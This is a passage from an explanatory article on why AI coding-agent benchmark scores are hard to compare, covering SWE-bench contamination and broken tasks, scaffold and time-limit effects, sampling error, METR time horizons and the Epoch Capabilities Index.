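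The audits found faults in at least 16% of Verified's tasks and about 30% of Pro's, and Pro's faults probably lowered scores overall. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired version of Pro, slightly higher than the 96.0% Anthropic reported for it on Verified. The repairs made Pro's tasks easier, so the difference between these scores does not reliably show that Verified is less contaminated.

Contamination and broken tasks also interact. OpenAI points out that a model that has seen a task may know details that the tests require but the issue omits. Adding a missing function name to the issue, for example, would remove the advantage of a model that remembered it. The effect of contamination therefore depends on how many tasks are broken, so nobody can assign each problem a fixed number of points.

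### Scaffolds, time limits and computing resources

Claude Mythos Preview's two scores came from the same developer, but scores from different developers usually also differ in scaffold and budget. CAIS tested several models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, with 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes per task. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

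| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by about 4 points in the developers' figures but trails it by about 6 when both models run in the Terminus-2 scaffold. Sharing a scaffold makes the test conditions more equal, but the comparison isn't obviously fairer, because a customer who buys GPT-5.4 for programming would probably use it in Codex.

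The choice of scaffold can change a model's score by more than the gap between the two suites. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the open model Devstral-2 on Verified in two scaffolds. It resolved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model trained in R2E-Gym, resolved 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore resolved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, but about the same number in R2E-Gym.

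Time limits affect scores because a model that produces text slowly completes fewer steps before the limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82%. When Anthropic raised the limit to four hours and used repaired versions of some tasks, the score rose to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. *Benchmarks as Software* examines the repairs to 28 of the suite's 89 tasks. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Scores from before and after such repairs are therefore not comparable, but the old rankings may still be about right.

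Computing resources affect SWE-bench scores less than Terminal-Bench scores. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times each with different amounts of memory, and quintupling the usual amount raised the score by 1.54 points. Even the same settings can give different results on different machines. Terminal-Bench 2.1's maintainers measured 81% for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic measured 83% for the same configuration.

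Setting reasoning effort to the maximum can also affect scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs examined.

METR measured the effect of changing its evaluation system when it moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models in both systems on its original task suite. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

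| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, but they mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and both systems used the same tasks. METR therefore compared the results task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. It suspects the two models were sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's longer horizon in Inspect may be due to chance. When METR repeated the comparison on its enlarged suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and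 119 in Inspect, so the effect was either small or specific to the old tasks.

### Sampling error

As with SWE-rebench's small batches, a score also depends on which tasks the suite happens to contain. For an agent that resolves 80% of 500 tasks, the 95% interval extends

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. It doesn't include any of the effects of scaffolds, time limits or broken tests.

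More runs on the same tasks don't remove this error, but they do reduce the separate error caused by variation between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points between runs. The variation was just as high when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token, which in theory should make every run the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

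Two agents are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Suppose agent A resolves 83% of 500 tasks and agent B resolves 80%, with 25 tasks resolved only by A and 10 only by B. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so A is probably better. If the agents had achieved the same scores on two different sets of 500 tasks, the margin would be 4.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

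Comparisons between Verified and Pro lack this advantage because the suites have no tasks in common. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the gap is clearly real but its exact size is uncertain.

### Human time as a common unit

If researchers knew how long each task takes a human, they could convert the results from any suite into time horizons and compare them. This only works if an hour of human time means the same thing in each suite.

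Kwa and colleagues estimated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified using the reviewers' time labels. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The doubling times probably differ because METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took longer than the labels indicated, and the gap was largest on the easiest tasks.

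This shortens the doubling time. Suppose a task labelled as 10 minutes takes a contractor 40 minutes, while one labelled as two hours does take two hours. When an agent's horizon moves from the shorter task to the longer one, it triples in contractor time (1.6 doublings) but grows twelvefold by the labels (3.6 doublings). For the same progress over the same period, a doubling time of 143 days in contractor time becomes 63 days by the labels.

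*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) differs even more in how it measures human time. Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming, records how long after a problem's publication each user submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt took the average of the five fastest users as the human time and found horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours for the strongest models in April 2026, with a doubling time of about 75 days. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The five fastest of many enthusiasts need far less time than a typical professional would, so the same performance gives a shorter horizon, and the gap doesn't show that the model was worse at mathematics than at software.

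Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted the results of nine existing benchmarks into time horizons. The leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics competitions and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard, though they grew at a similar rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon in programming may therefore be unable to do a two-minute task on a screen. In OSWorld, a benchmark of visual computer use, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its creators examined. People click on the right spot in no noticeable time, so measuring tasks by human time gives almost no weight to this skill, which the agents lacked.

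These figures are also approximate, because most benchmarks publish only an overall score. METR then assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of human time, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. Epoch AI gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks, and a score of just over 40% for the best systems of 2025. If every task took the median time, METR's formula would give these horizons:

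| Score | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 85% | 14 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |

At a score of 40%, the assumed slope has little effect on the result. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the suite, and at that level the result depends mostly on the assumed slope. The gap of 40 to 100 times is therefore out of date, and two-minute tasks can't provide a reliable new figure.

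For some suites, human effort barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR considers a horizon meaningless if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25). In tests of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder, and a person could skip through most of it.

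METR was more surprised by SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI suite of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with their actual prices. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 didn't vary significantly with price, even though a $1,000 job should generally take longer than a $100 job. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that he still didn't know why. The result shows that a plausible substitute for timing people can fail even in software, where measured times work fairly well. It isn't direct evidence against using human time, since nobody timed the jobs, and a client may pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers want it. For such suites, METR advises reporting the percentage of jobs completed or the money earned.

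### Linking suites through the models they share

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to estimate time horizons, doesn't need human times. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them. Its basic formula resembles METR's:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

Here $p$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program estimates $C_m$, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ from a large table of scores. The table can have gaps, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as they are linked by shared benchmarks through models in between. But AgentBench's overall score requires a result from every environment.

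Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro allow a simplified comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 resolves 80.8% of Verified tasks, or odds of 4.2 to 1, and 53.4% of Pro tasks, or odds of 1.15 to 1. Its odds are about 3.7 times better on Verified. If that ratio holds for other models, dividing their Verified odds by 3.7 should predict their Pro odds, which can be converted back to a score.

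| Model | Predicted on Pro | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 81% | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85% | 80.3% |

One number accounts for most of the shrinking gap between the suites. The predictions are too high for the strongest models, a kind of error that a separate slope for each benchmark can correct.

This method assumes that a single capability explains the scores, which is only roughly true. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview on Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but lower on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include images (54.9% versus 59.0%). A single number for each model can't represent both results. If a new model improved only at programming, its position in the index would depend on how many programming benchmarks Epoch AI included.

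The link also does not show why one suite gives higher scores. The factor of 3.7 could come from easier tasks, leaked solutions or fairer tests, and the predictions would be the same. If all models had memorised the same part of Verified, the program would estimate a lower difficulty for Verified. If only one developer's models had memorised that part, the program would overestimate their capability.

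The index also has no natural unit. It can show that one model is as far ahead of a second as the second is of a third, but not how much work any of them can do. Converting it into hours, as Naam did, requires comparing it with METR's horizons, so the result contains the errors of both.

### Proposals for better reporting

Academic researchers proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025, mainly for people who build suites. Builders are supposed to check that an agent can pass a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. They are also supposed to report the weaknesses they can't fix. These checks would have caught many of the broken tasks in Verified and Pro before anyone published a score. But they can't make scores from different scaffolds comparable, and a suite that passes every check can still leak later.

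The Holistic Agent Leaderboard evaluates many models on several benchmarks in one system, which removes accidental differences in the software used to run the tests. It also reports cost along with accuracy and uses language models to search the records of runs for shortcuts. However, the CAIS results show that a shared scaffold can favour one developer's models, so it helps to publish a second score from the scaffold that each developer recommends.

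Limits on time and memory need similar care. Terminal-Bench chose the limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then picking a setting that didn't affect the results. When Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it gave the evaluation a new version number and retested the most important models. It also removed the older scores from its default chart, so readers can't mistake the effect of a new scaffold for progress.

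Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, mainly to help people who see only the headline number. For example, an engineering director might see "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganise a team around it. An audit trail would at least let the director check whether the system scores as well on the tasks that reviewers consider sound.

If the audit trail included each task's result and the reviewers' verdict on it, outsiders could also compare two agents task by task, with a much smaller margin of error. They still couldn't convert a SWE-bench Verified score into a SWE-bench Pro score. But if the same models had attempted both suites, outsiders could check whether the relationship between the two sets of scores changes after removing the broken and leaked tasks.
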